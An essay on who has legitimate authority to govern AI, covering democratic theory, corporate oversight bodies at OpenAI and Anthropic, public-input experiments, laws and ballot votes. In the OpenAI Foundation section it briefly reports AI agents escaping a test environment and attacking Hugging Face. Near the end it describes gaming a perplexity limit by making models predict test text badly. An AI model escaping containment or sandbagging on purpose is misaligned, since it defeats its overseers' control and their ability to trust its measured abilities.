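Few of the people who have been harmed by AI so far had any influence over how companies built it. A support agent in Manila has no say in OpenAI's next model, and xAI ran turbines near Boxtown before the county had approved them. Critics say that such decisions lack legitimacy, meaning that the people who make them have no right to bind or greatly affect so many others. Good judgement alone doesn't give anyone that right. A neighbour who might invest a person's savings better than they do still isn't entitled to take over the account.

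### Cremer and Kemp's case for democracy

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Cremer worked at FHI and Kemp at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn helped found, so they were criticising their own field.

Their evidence that few people share this outlook is limited. They point out that most philosophers aren't consequentialists, and cite a 2007 survey of 760 transhumanists, 90% of them men, but neither fact shows what the general public thinks. The approach's implications are a better reason to doubt that most people share it. Many people would call it a success if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without any more major technological progress, but Bostrom's definition would count that as an existential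 catastrophe, along with a nuclear war that killed everyone.

Cremer and Kemp object to relying on one unpopular view when everyone has to live with the results, though they accept that such a view can be true. Toby Ord has proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that making humanity safe already involves choices about values. A transhumanist may see a long pause in AI as a threat to humanity's potential, while someone else may see AI itself as the threat. A government has to act on one view or the other before any Long Reflection begins.

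Cremer and Kemp also worry that governments could use fear of extinction as an excuse for extreme powers. Bostrom has suggested that if some future invention made mass destruction easy, preventing it might require everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. The scenario was hypothetical, but he published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the disaster's severity. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since a government that is already failing has more reason to use them.

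Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge policies for reducing existential risk. They argue that humanity's future is a shared project, so excluding people from it requires a very good reason. They add that diverse groups can solve some problems better than groups of similar experts, and that voters are unlikely to accept a plan that might kill many of them. Citizens are often more cautious than their governments.

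Caution isn't always safer, though. A public that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. If Amodei is right about medicine, an assembly that banned powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe or might cause millions of avoidable deaths. Cremer and Kemp have a stronger argument when they say that the people who would live with either result should choose.

### Whether a small field may specialise

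Some effective altruists reply that an unrepresentative field doesn't wrong anyone. They argue that longtermists care far more than most people about extinction research and far less about most other public questions, so everyone may be better off if each group has extra influence over what it cares about most.

Suppose longtermists value getting their way on extinction research at 9 points and on hospitals at 1, and the reverse is true for everyone else. If each group decides the policy it cares about more, each gets 9 points, compared with an expected 5 if they toss a coin over each policy.

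Trading concessions stops working when both groups care strongly about the same decision. Both could care a great deal about whether to release an AI that might kill people or take their jobs, and no trade could then give both what they want. Polls on extinction suggest that the public does care.

Defenders can add that dominating a research field doesn't mean dominating policy, because a law needs support from voters and legislators who aren't longtermists. This is a good answer for asteroid research but a poor one for AI, because a company can release a model, or choose what values it expresses to millions of users, without the agreement of those voters or legislators. Specialisation can therefore justify a longtermist research institute, but not control by longtermists or accelerationists of a technology that nobody can avoid. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in a later version of *Democratising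 Risk*, add that the techno-utopian approach suits elites who are contributing to the danger.

### Foreigners and future people

These complaints rest on the "all-affected" principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, contrast it with the "all-subjected" principle, which includes only people whom the decision binds or coerces. An American law on AI safety binds companies in California but not the support agent in Manila, though it may affect her by changing how soon AI can do her job.

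Taken literally, the all-affected principle would shift a great deal of power. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so they would be a small minority in any equal vote on American AI. It is also hard to know in advance whom a decision will affect. If the company cancels a model, the agent keeps her job and the model never affects her, but she needed a say before the company decided. Giving a say to everyone a decision might affect solves that problem, but for a general-purpose technology that means nearly everyone.

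Including future people makes the principle even harder to apply. Longtermists complain that future people have no vote, but if even 10¹⁴ of them each had one, the eight billion people alive now would hold 0.008% of the total. Someone alive now would have to vote on behalf of future people, and whoever chose that person would effectively rule.

Some philosophers doubt that the principle covers future people, partly because today's choices affect who will be born. Ludvig Beckman argues that present governments can't rule future people, who will be free to repeal today's laws. His argument works for a tax, but nobody could reverse human extinction or a dictatorship that AI had made permanent. Future people's claim to some representation is therefore strongest for irreversible decisions.

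### Institutional longtermism and the substitution test

Schmidt and Barrett define institutional longtermism as the view that people should often give significant weight to long-term effects when they evaluate institutions. Institutions can last for centuries, and they have far more power than individual donors. The United States government alone spent about $6 trillion in 2022. Institutional longtermists can also aim to help people over the next few thousand years, which requires fewer assumptions than planning for billions.

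Longtermist policies may conflict with political legitimacy. Common theories of legitimacy require that citizens consent to their government, choose its actions by a fair procedure, or could reasonably accept its reasons. Citizens who don't share longtermist priorities might never authorise them. Schmidt and Barrett answer that preventing extinction also protects people alive today, and they cite a survey in which most lawyers and laypeople thought the law should protect future people more than it does.

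Schmidt and Barrett also discuss John Halstead's argument that nearly every major theory of democracy allows very high stakes to override democratic procedure. If 10²⁴ lives depend on what governments do, that exception could apply all the time. The two think longtermists should support democracy anyway, because democracies tend to go to war less, tend to have better human rights records, and did better in one attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals. But this defence makes democracy a means to an end, so anyone who relied on it alone would have to abandon democracy if convinced that rule by an AI would produce better results.

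In a post on an effective altruist forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutional longtermism is incompatible with democracy. In their "substitution test", they replace the features of democracy one at a time and consider whether the result is still a democracy.

| Feature of democracy | What they think longtermism needs instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Officials regularly return to voters | Permanent institutions | A council for future generations whose members serve for life |
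| Later majorities can change course | Entrenched decisions | AI safety rules that need 90% support to amend |
| Officials answer to the people they govern | Officials who answer to future people and are shielded from living voters | A guaranteed budget and 20-year terms |
| The future stays open to debate | Experts who settle society's direction | A panel of AI safety experts whose decisions are binding |

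People could still hold elections after all four changes, but their votes would decide very little. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that survival might be worth this loss, but they want longtermists to admit that it is a loss.

One reader replied that longtermism doesn't require the items in the second column, though a longtermist might like to have them. A law that an ordinary majority can repeal still does some good. For example, a safety law with a 10% chance of repeal at each four-yearly election has a 59% chance of lasting 20 years, which could cover the most dangerous period. The reader also pointed out that a government could spend a tenth of its budget on the long term and leave the rest to normal politics, and that future people will probably know better than people alive now how to help later generations.

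This reply works for minimal longtermism. The test is a better objection to people who want to keep voters from deciding questions about the far future. The test also raises a problem for AI companies that let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. No later majority can recall the weights, so releasing them takes a choice away from future citizens more completely than a 90% rule would.

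### A Rawlsian doubt about democracy

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it, or even which generation they would belong to. He thought they would insist on a set of equal liberties, including an equal right to vote. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that existential risk gives these people a reason not to insist on that right.

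People who didn't know which generation they belonged to would want earlier generations to have kept humanity alive. Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracies are always best at this. One vote almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to study difficult subjects or correct their biases, and politicians prefer policies that pay off before the next election. Nobody knows which system would do better, so Porter and Gibbons think justice should permit experiments with non-democratic systems that keep all the other liberties. Such a system might give informed voters more influence, or replace elections with lotteries.

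They compare the choice to betting on horses. A man who sees a colt with three legs in casts has reason to doubt that it will win every race, even if he hasn't examined the other horses. They offer this as one reason against requiring democracy, which other reasons might outweigh. They don't claim to know that democracy is worse than the alternatives, and they set aside Rawls's argument that an equal vote supports citizens' self-respect.

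Defenders of democracy often cite Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 1,001 voters has a 55% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Porter and Gibbons think that voters are too badly informed about existential risk for the theorem to help, and point out that policies to reduce it are rarely on the ballot. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that experts may not be much better than anyone else at predicting the far future, in which case a diverse crowd could still be the better choice.

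The Rawlsian argument has its own weakness, because no liberty could pass its test. Free speech probably doesn't always minimise existential risk, since it lets people publish dangerous research, but Porter and Gibbons would keep it. Their comparison with a man at the races, who loses only his stake, also leaves out how hard it may be to end a failed experiment, since people who have given up the vote can't vote to get it back.

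Nor does the argument help AI companies much. Their leaders face short-term pressure too, from investors and competitors.

### What "democratising AI" means

Many AI companies say they want to democratise AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things they might mean:

- Democratising use makes AI cheap and easy for everyone to use.
- Democratising development lets more people help to build it. More than 1,000 volunteers worked on the language model BLOOM, for example, which handles 46 languages.
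- Democratising profits spreads the money. Under a proposed "windfall clause", a company would promise to donate much of its profit if that profit ever became enormous, for instance more than 1% of the world's economic output.
- Democratising governance gives more people influence over decisions about all of these.

Widening access to AI, sharing its benefits and giving the public control over it can conflict. Software that finds new drugs can also find new poisons, and most people who would benefit from the drugs don't need to run the software. If the public wanted to restrict it, governing it democratically would mean letting fewer people use it. Seger and colleagues conclude that democratic governance takes priority, because wider access is democratic only if the people it affects want it.

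Stability AI decided to release its image generator for anyone to download. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company, defended the decision by warning against leaving such a powerful technology to a "centralised, unelected entity". But Stability AI was also unelected, and it made the decision on everyone's behalf.

In research papers, "democratisation" usually means easier access, according to *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024). *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that the public could hardly control large language models anyway, because building them takes so much money, energy and organisation. It compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful bodies can run. The comparison partly undermines the argument, because citizens can control nuclear plants without running them, through elected governments that license the plants and sometimes close them.

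### Himmelreich's objections

Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains his main argument before criticising it. He argues that public participation needs a justification because it is slow and expensive. AI might justify it if it coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives or drew them into new systems of cooperation, but Himmelreich thinks it does none of these. If a court uses AI to help decide who goes to prison, for instance, the coercion comes from the court, which already had that power.

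Himmelreich also argues that public participation duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral problems of its own and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters. A retired lawyer can attend ten evening consultations more easily than a nurse who works nights, so consulting the public may give more influence to people who already have plenty of it. He would rather make the agencies that carry out the law more democratic.

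Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is coercive in a broader sense, because people can't opt out of it once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. Electricity is coercive by that standard too, and governments regulate it, so the comparison supports public control of AI, though mainly through regulators, as Himmelreich would prefer.

Their other, stronger reply is that developers make moral choices when they design a system. A bank's software could approve the same proportion of applicants from every ethnic group, or everyone below the same estimated risk of default. Each rule is fair in one sense, but the two rules would give loans to different people. Somebody has to choose between them, and that choice isn't purely technical.

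The two sides are closer than Himmelreich's title suggests. Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups to have real power, including the power to reject a system, but they don't think everyone should take part in every decision. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, grant that democratisation may have drawbacks but consider eight common arguments against it mistaken.

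Himmelreich's proposal also counts as democratising governance in Seger and colleagues' sense. His objection that participation is redundant depends on existing institutions doing their job. A bank regulator can already investigate unfair lending, but in many countries no agency has the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous general-purpose model.

### The case for each candidate

Companies know their systems better than any outsider, and they can withdraw a faulty model within hours. They also compete, so a customer who dislikes one company's choices can switch to another, which would be impossible if a single authority controlled AI. These are good reasons to let companies decide what their products cost and how they work, but they are much weaker when the harm falls on people who never chose the product. Seger and colleagues give the example of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil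 spill, which they attribute largely to BP's cost-cutting. People on the Gulf coast could not have protected themselves by buying from another company.

A government can make every company in its territory obey the same rules, so careful companies don't lose out to reckless ones. Voters can remove it, and courts can overrule it. No other candidate for governing AI has both the power to enforce a decision and an established way for the public to reverse it. But legislatures are often deadlocked, and voters in one country can't hold another country's government to account. A government could also use AI to avoid accountability to its own voters, so giving it more control over the technology is safe only if courts and legislatures can still restrain it.

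International bodies could address effects that cross borders, and each country's fear that its rivals will carry on if it slows down. Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which the United States had tried during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research. AI is harder to restrict because it is far more useful than weather modification. International bodies also represent governments, many of them unelected, rather than people. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with 10,000 people, has one vote, the same as India, with 1.4 billion.

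The argument for letting experts decide is that AI is difficult and mistakes could be fatal. Gregory and Maheshwari, who don't want experts to rule, still think that an AI safety researcher understands the technical risks better than the average legislator. Similarly, passengers don't vote on whether an aircraft is fit to fly. But they all want to land safely, whereas people disagree about what they want from AI. An expert may be able to estimate that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but whether possible cures are worth that risk is a question about values, which technical training doesn't answer.

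Citizens chosen by lot can hear from experts without having to please donors or win re-election. Organisers choose them at random while matching the population's age, sex and other characteristics, so the group isn't limited to people who enjoy public meetings. Such a group could represent the whole world. Seger and colleagues think this representativeness gives it a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy than open consultation has. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues argue that companies, governments and international bodies can gain legitimacy by using democratic processes for decisions that affect society as a whole.

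A small group can still differ from the public by chance. If 55% of people would support a policy after hearing the evidence, a random group of 101 would reject it about one time in six. The organisers can also influence the answer through their choice of question and experts. A company or government can ignore the group's decision unless it has bound itself in advance to follow it.

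## Ways of sharing control that have been tried

Some AI companies and governments have let outsiders take part in decisions about AI. How much power they share depends on who takes part, what those people can decide, whether the result is binding, and what changes because of it. For example, one official who can block the sale of a dangerous product has more power than a thousand people whose advice a company can ignore.

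### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended its non-profit parent's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California resisted, and in October 2025 accepted a different plan in return for commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' potential gains. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

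Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for delays to models and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. OpenAI has published few details about when and why the committee stepped in.

It is less clear how much the committee knows about what happens inside OpenAI. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Around 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise they were its own. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that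 they have staff to help them oversee the company.

The two boards also overlap. In September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, although OpenAI had until late October to name a second. A director who has approved a launch for the company might have to decide, for the Foundation, whether to overrule that approval. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The two delays are some evidence against him, but postponing a product costs a company much less than cancelling it.

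The duty to put the mission first may also be narrow. Not For Private Gain objects that it doesn't explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying. The directors would have to ignore profit when deciding whether a model was safe to release, but perhaps not when deciding whether to oppose a law on releasing models.

The public has a formal role only through the attorneys general. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a non-profit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means everyone on Earth. But only Delaware's voters, about 0.01% of the world's population, elect this official. The attorneys general still achieved more than any public consultation has, because OpenAI needed them not to object.

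### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The company's main answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it chooses | All | Four of seven |
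| Power to halt a model's release | Yes, through its safety committee | Only through the directors it chooses |
| Who chooses its members | Its existing directors | Its existing trustees |
| Financial stake in the company | About 26% in October 2025 | None |

Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, and trustees have since elected their own successors. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the group looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Bernanke, for example, is an expert on financial crises but would presumably need help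 to judge whether a model might escape its developers' control.

The trust gained its power slowly. Lawyers who designed it explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would begin by choosing one of five directors and eventually choose three. Its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, was joining the board. Another appointee resigned the next month, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees had still not filled the seat on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so for several months the trust's appointees could not outvote the others. Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break a tie.

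The trust can generally remove the directors it elects, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its stock market filing. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the directors against releasing it. They could then replace any directors they had elected who ignored this advice, but that might take too long if the release was a week away.

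The founders control most other shareholder decisions through their special share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company as saying that members of the public who buy shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". But if most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public shareholders' vote. The share also lapses if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, whereas the trust has no such expiry.

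Someone also has to be able to restrain the trustees. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter warn against giving the guardians of a company's mission irrevocable power. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts their example, Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand there, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

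Before Anthropic's listing, a large enough majority of its investors could abolish the trust. Fried preferred this arrangement to OpenAI's because he expected the threat to make the trustees careful, though he called the structure untested. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust now that the company is public. They may care more about safety than outside investors do, as the 1,200 employees who asked for a slowdown apparently did. But the founders run the company that the trust is supposed to oversee, and most employees own shares in it. The trust is therefore weakest when everyone at Anthropic wants to go ahead, and most useful when the founders are divided or the staff disagree with them.

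### Asking the public how models should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways for the public to influence technology, let ordinary Americans write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles. During training, a model compares possible answers and favours those that better follow the principles. Anthropic's staff had written most of the list and borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

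*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public version was made. A survey company recruited about 1,000 adults who matched the country's population in age, gender, income and geography, and screened them for some familiarity with AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote for or against short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so a typical participant voted on only a few dozen statements.

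Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote. The researchers kept statements that were popular in both groups it found, which excluded those that most people liked but one group strongly opposed. Participants split, for example, over whether AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The researchers also removed duplicates and reworded the remaining statements so that a model could train on them. This gave the researchers some influence over the result, even though they didn't choose the principles.

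About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what one should avoid.

The researchers then trained two small models, identical except for their constitutions. The models did equally well at maths and language tasks, people rated them equally helpful and harmless, and they reflected similar political views. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, including age, race and disability. Its questions deliberately leave out information. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which was bad with computers. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model picks the old man. The difference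 in bias could have come from the wording of the principles rather than the values behind them, since the two lists were written in different styles.

Anthropic had not promised to follow the results, and it never released the public's model as a product. It did add a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024, but this was a small change given that a thousand people had written a whole constitution. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its old list with a much longer document, which its staff wrote after asking outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. The public had more direct influence over the experimental model in 2023 than over the rules for the models Anthropic released.

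OpenAI tried something similar in 2023 by paying outside teams to design the process. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* programme received almost 1,000 applications from 113 countries and gave ten teams $100,000 each. One team used a language model to write five statements that together represented the range of opinion in a group. In a test with 100 Americans, most felt that one of the statements represented them well. OpenAI said in advance that the experiments were not meant to bind it. Afterwards, it reported that people's views could change from one day to the next and that those with poor internet access were hard to reach. It also set up a small team to keep working on public input.

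For *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), more than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible answers to difficult requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some rules and left others alone. For instance, it refused to let models produce political messages tailored to particular people, because of the danger of mass persuasion.

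This refusal was probably wise, since a majority can be wrong about manipulation. But OpenAI chose the requests, interpreted the answers and decided which to accept. A company can learn from such a survey without giving up any control. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab later organised a forum on AI agents for people in the United States and India, with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and other firms taking part. Involving several companies makes it harder for any one to design the questions to suit itself, though each could still ignore the answers.

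Taiwan gave its citizens more influence over a narrower problem. Criminals were using AI to make fake advertisements in which celebrities appeared to recommend investments. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, and from those who volunteered it selected about 450 who, as a group, resembled the population. They met online in groups of around ten to discuss what platforms should have to do. The participants strongly supported making platforms check who was paying for advertisements and holding them responsible when they didn't. The legislature passed a law with similar requirements that July.

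The government might have proposed such a law anyway, so nobody can be sure how much difference the citizens made. But legislators could make the citizens' advice binding, which neither Anthropic's participants nor OpenAI's could count on. It also helped that almost everyone wanted fewer fraudulent advertisements, whereas a group asked whether to build superintelligence would have much more to disagree about.

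### Voluntary promises and the power to halt

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

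The companies will therefore have to choose auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. They will also hire the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Anthropic's leaked bill. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would risk angering the president but might not break any law.

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing their models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Some of them may have had good security that they didn't disclose because describing it could help thieves, but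 the public has little reason to rely on a promise that outsiders can't check.

A law can give officials the power to stop a company that breaks its promises. Since August 2026, the EU's *AI Act* has allowed the European Commission to require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model in the European Union. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Europeans can influence the Commission only indirectly, through their governments and the European Parliament. The main limitation is that the Commission can remove a model only from the European market, so the company could continue to train it and use it in California.

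In the United States, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a federal testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. A government with the power to halt development would still have to decide when to use it. The bill would give much of the initial work to the Department of Energy, which has experience with nuclear weapons but also a mission to promote American technology.

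### Public ownership

Nationalisation would address Crary's complaint that longtermists ignore who owns AI, and it would let the public receive the profits directly. It would also concentrate control of AI in the state, which already controls the army and the police. People who fear an AI-assisted coup most want to avoid that concentration of power.

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) makes the more modest proposal that the government build its own computing centres and models, employ its own experts, and leave private companies in business under stricter regulation. A hospital that didn't trust a commercial model could then use a public one, and officials could ask government experts about the technology instead of depending on companies to explain it. This would give the government an alternative to private AI, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company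 from building something dangerous.

Switzerland has tried sharing control of AI on a small scale. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on more than 1,000 languages, and published its weights and details of its training data. Anyone can examine how it works, which is impossible with most commercial models. But Swiss voters did not decide how Apertus should behave, and it is much less capable than the models that worry people most.

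Owning part of a company doesn't guarantee control of it either. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It got no seat on the board and promised, with a few exceptions, to vote as the board recommended. Taxpayers gain if the shares rise, but they have no more say over Intel's chips than before. A government that took a similar stake in an AI company would share in its wealth but leave its decisions to the same people. It would also have a financial reason not to regulate the company too strictly.

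### The votes on data centres

American voters had a direct say over data centres on 3 November 2026, when they voted on 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The measures proposed various restrictions on construction. Voters sided against the industry almost everywhere, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

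These votes show that people without technical training can make decisions that matter to AI companies. Residents were deciding whether to accept a large building and its effects nearby, which didn't require understanding how a language model works. Where a measure was binding, the company couldn't ignore the result.

The voters could decide only about their own towns, though. A company that loses in one place can build in another, perhaps where land is cheap and residents are less organised. A vote against a data centre elsewhere could make matters worse for the people of Boxtown, who live near xAI's turbines, if companies built more data centres near them instead. Patients and students who might benefit from the computing power had no vote either, unless they lived in those towns. A town that rejects a data centre also has no influence over which models companies train in the data centres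 that are built.

If enough towns refuse, the votes could still slow AI down by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. This would be a clumsy way to control the technology because it would affect medical models as well as dangerous ones, but voters had been offered few other ways to control it.

### Who would set the limit

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The requirement for public buy-in is unusual because it would apply even if every expert thought the technology was safe. People could still refuse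 superintelligence because they didn't want to lose their jobs or live in a world run by machines.

The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. The institute is a campaign group, but later surveys by other organisations also found that most Americans want AI development to slow down.

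The statement is too short to explain who would decide whether the conditions had been met. Suppose 70% of Americans supported superintelligence while most people in Europe opposed it. If each country judged for itself, American companies could go ahead and Europeans would share the risk. If every country had to agree, one government could deny everyone the benefits. Scientific consensus is just as hard to define, because it could depend on whether scientists who work for AI companies are counted. Even so, a country can hold a referendum without first settling how the whole world should vote, and an imperfect test of public support would give people more influence than they have now.

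Altman and Brockman's November 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence would let AI companies decide. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. If a passage has *N* pieces and the model gives the correct ones probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

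(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. The companies could agree, for example, not to train any model whose perplexity on a certain set of texts would be below 5 until everyone was satisfied with the safeguards. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because companies can often predict it before training a large model, since it usually falls smoothly as they use more computing power and data.

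Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Two models could have the same perplexity even if only one had learned to break into computer systems during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover.

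Kaplan also warned that companies could easily game the measure, for example by training a model to predict the test passages badly while keeping its other abilities. Even honest companies would have trouble comparing results, because their models divide text into pieces of different sizes. They could correct for this by measuring how well each model predicts a given number of characters.

Even with a better measure, someone would still have to decide who should choose the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic know more than anyone else about what their models can do, but both would earn more from a higher limit, and both might welcome a limit that stopped a rival from overtaking them. A government could approve the limit and make it binding on companies that hadn't agreed to it, including new ones. It would then need its own staff to test the models, because a regulator that relied on the companies'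 figures couldn't know when a company had exceeded the limit.
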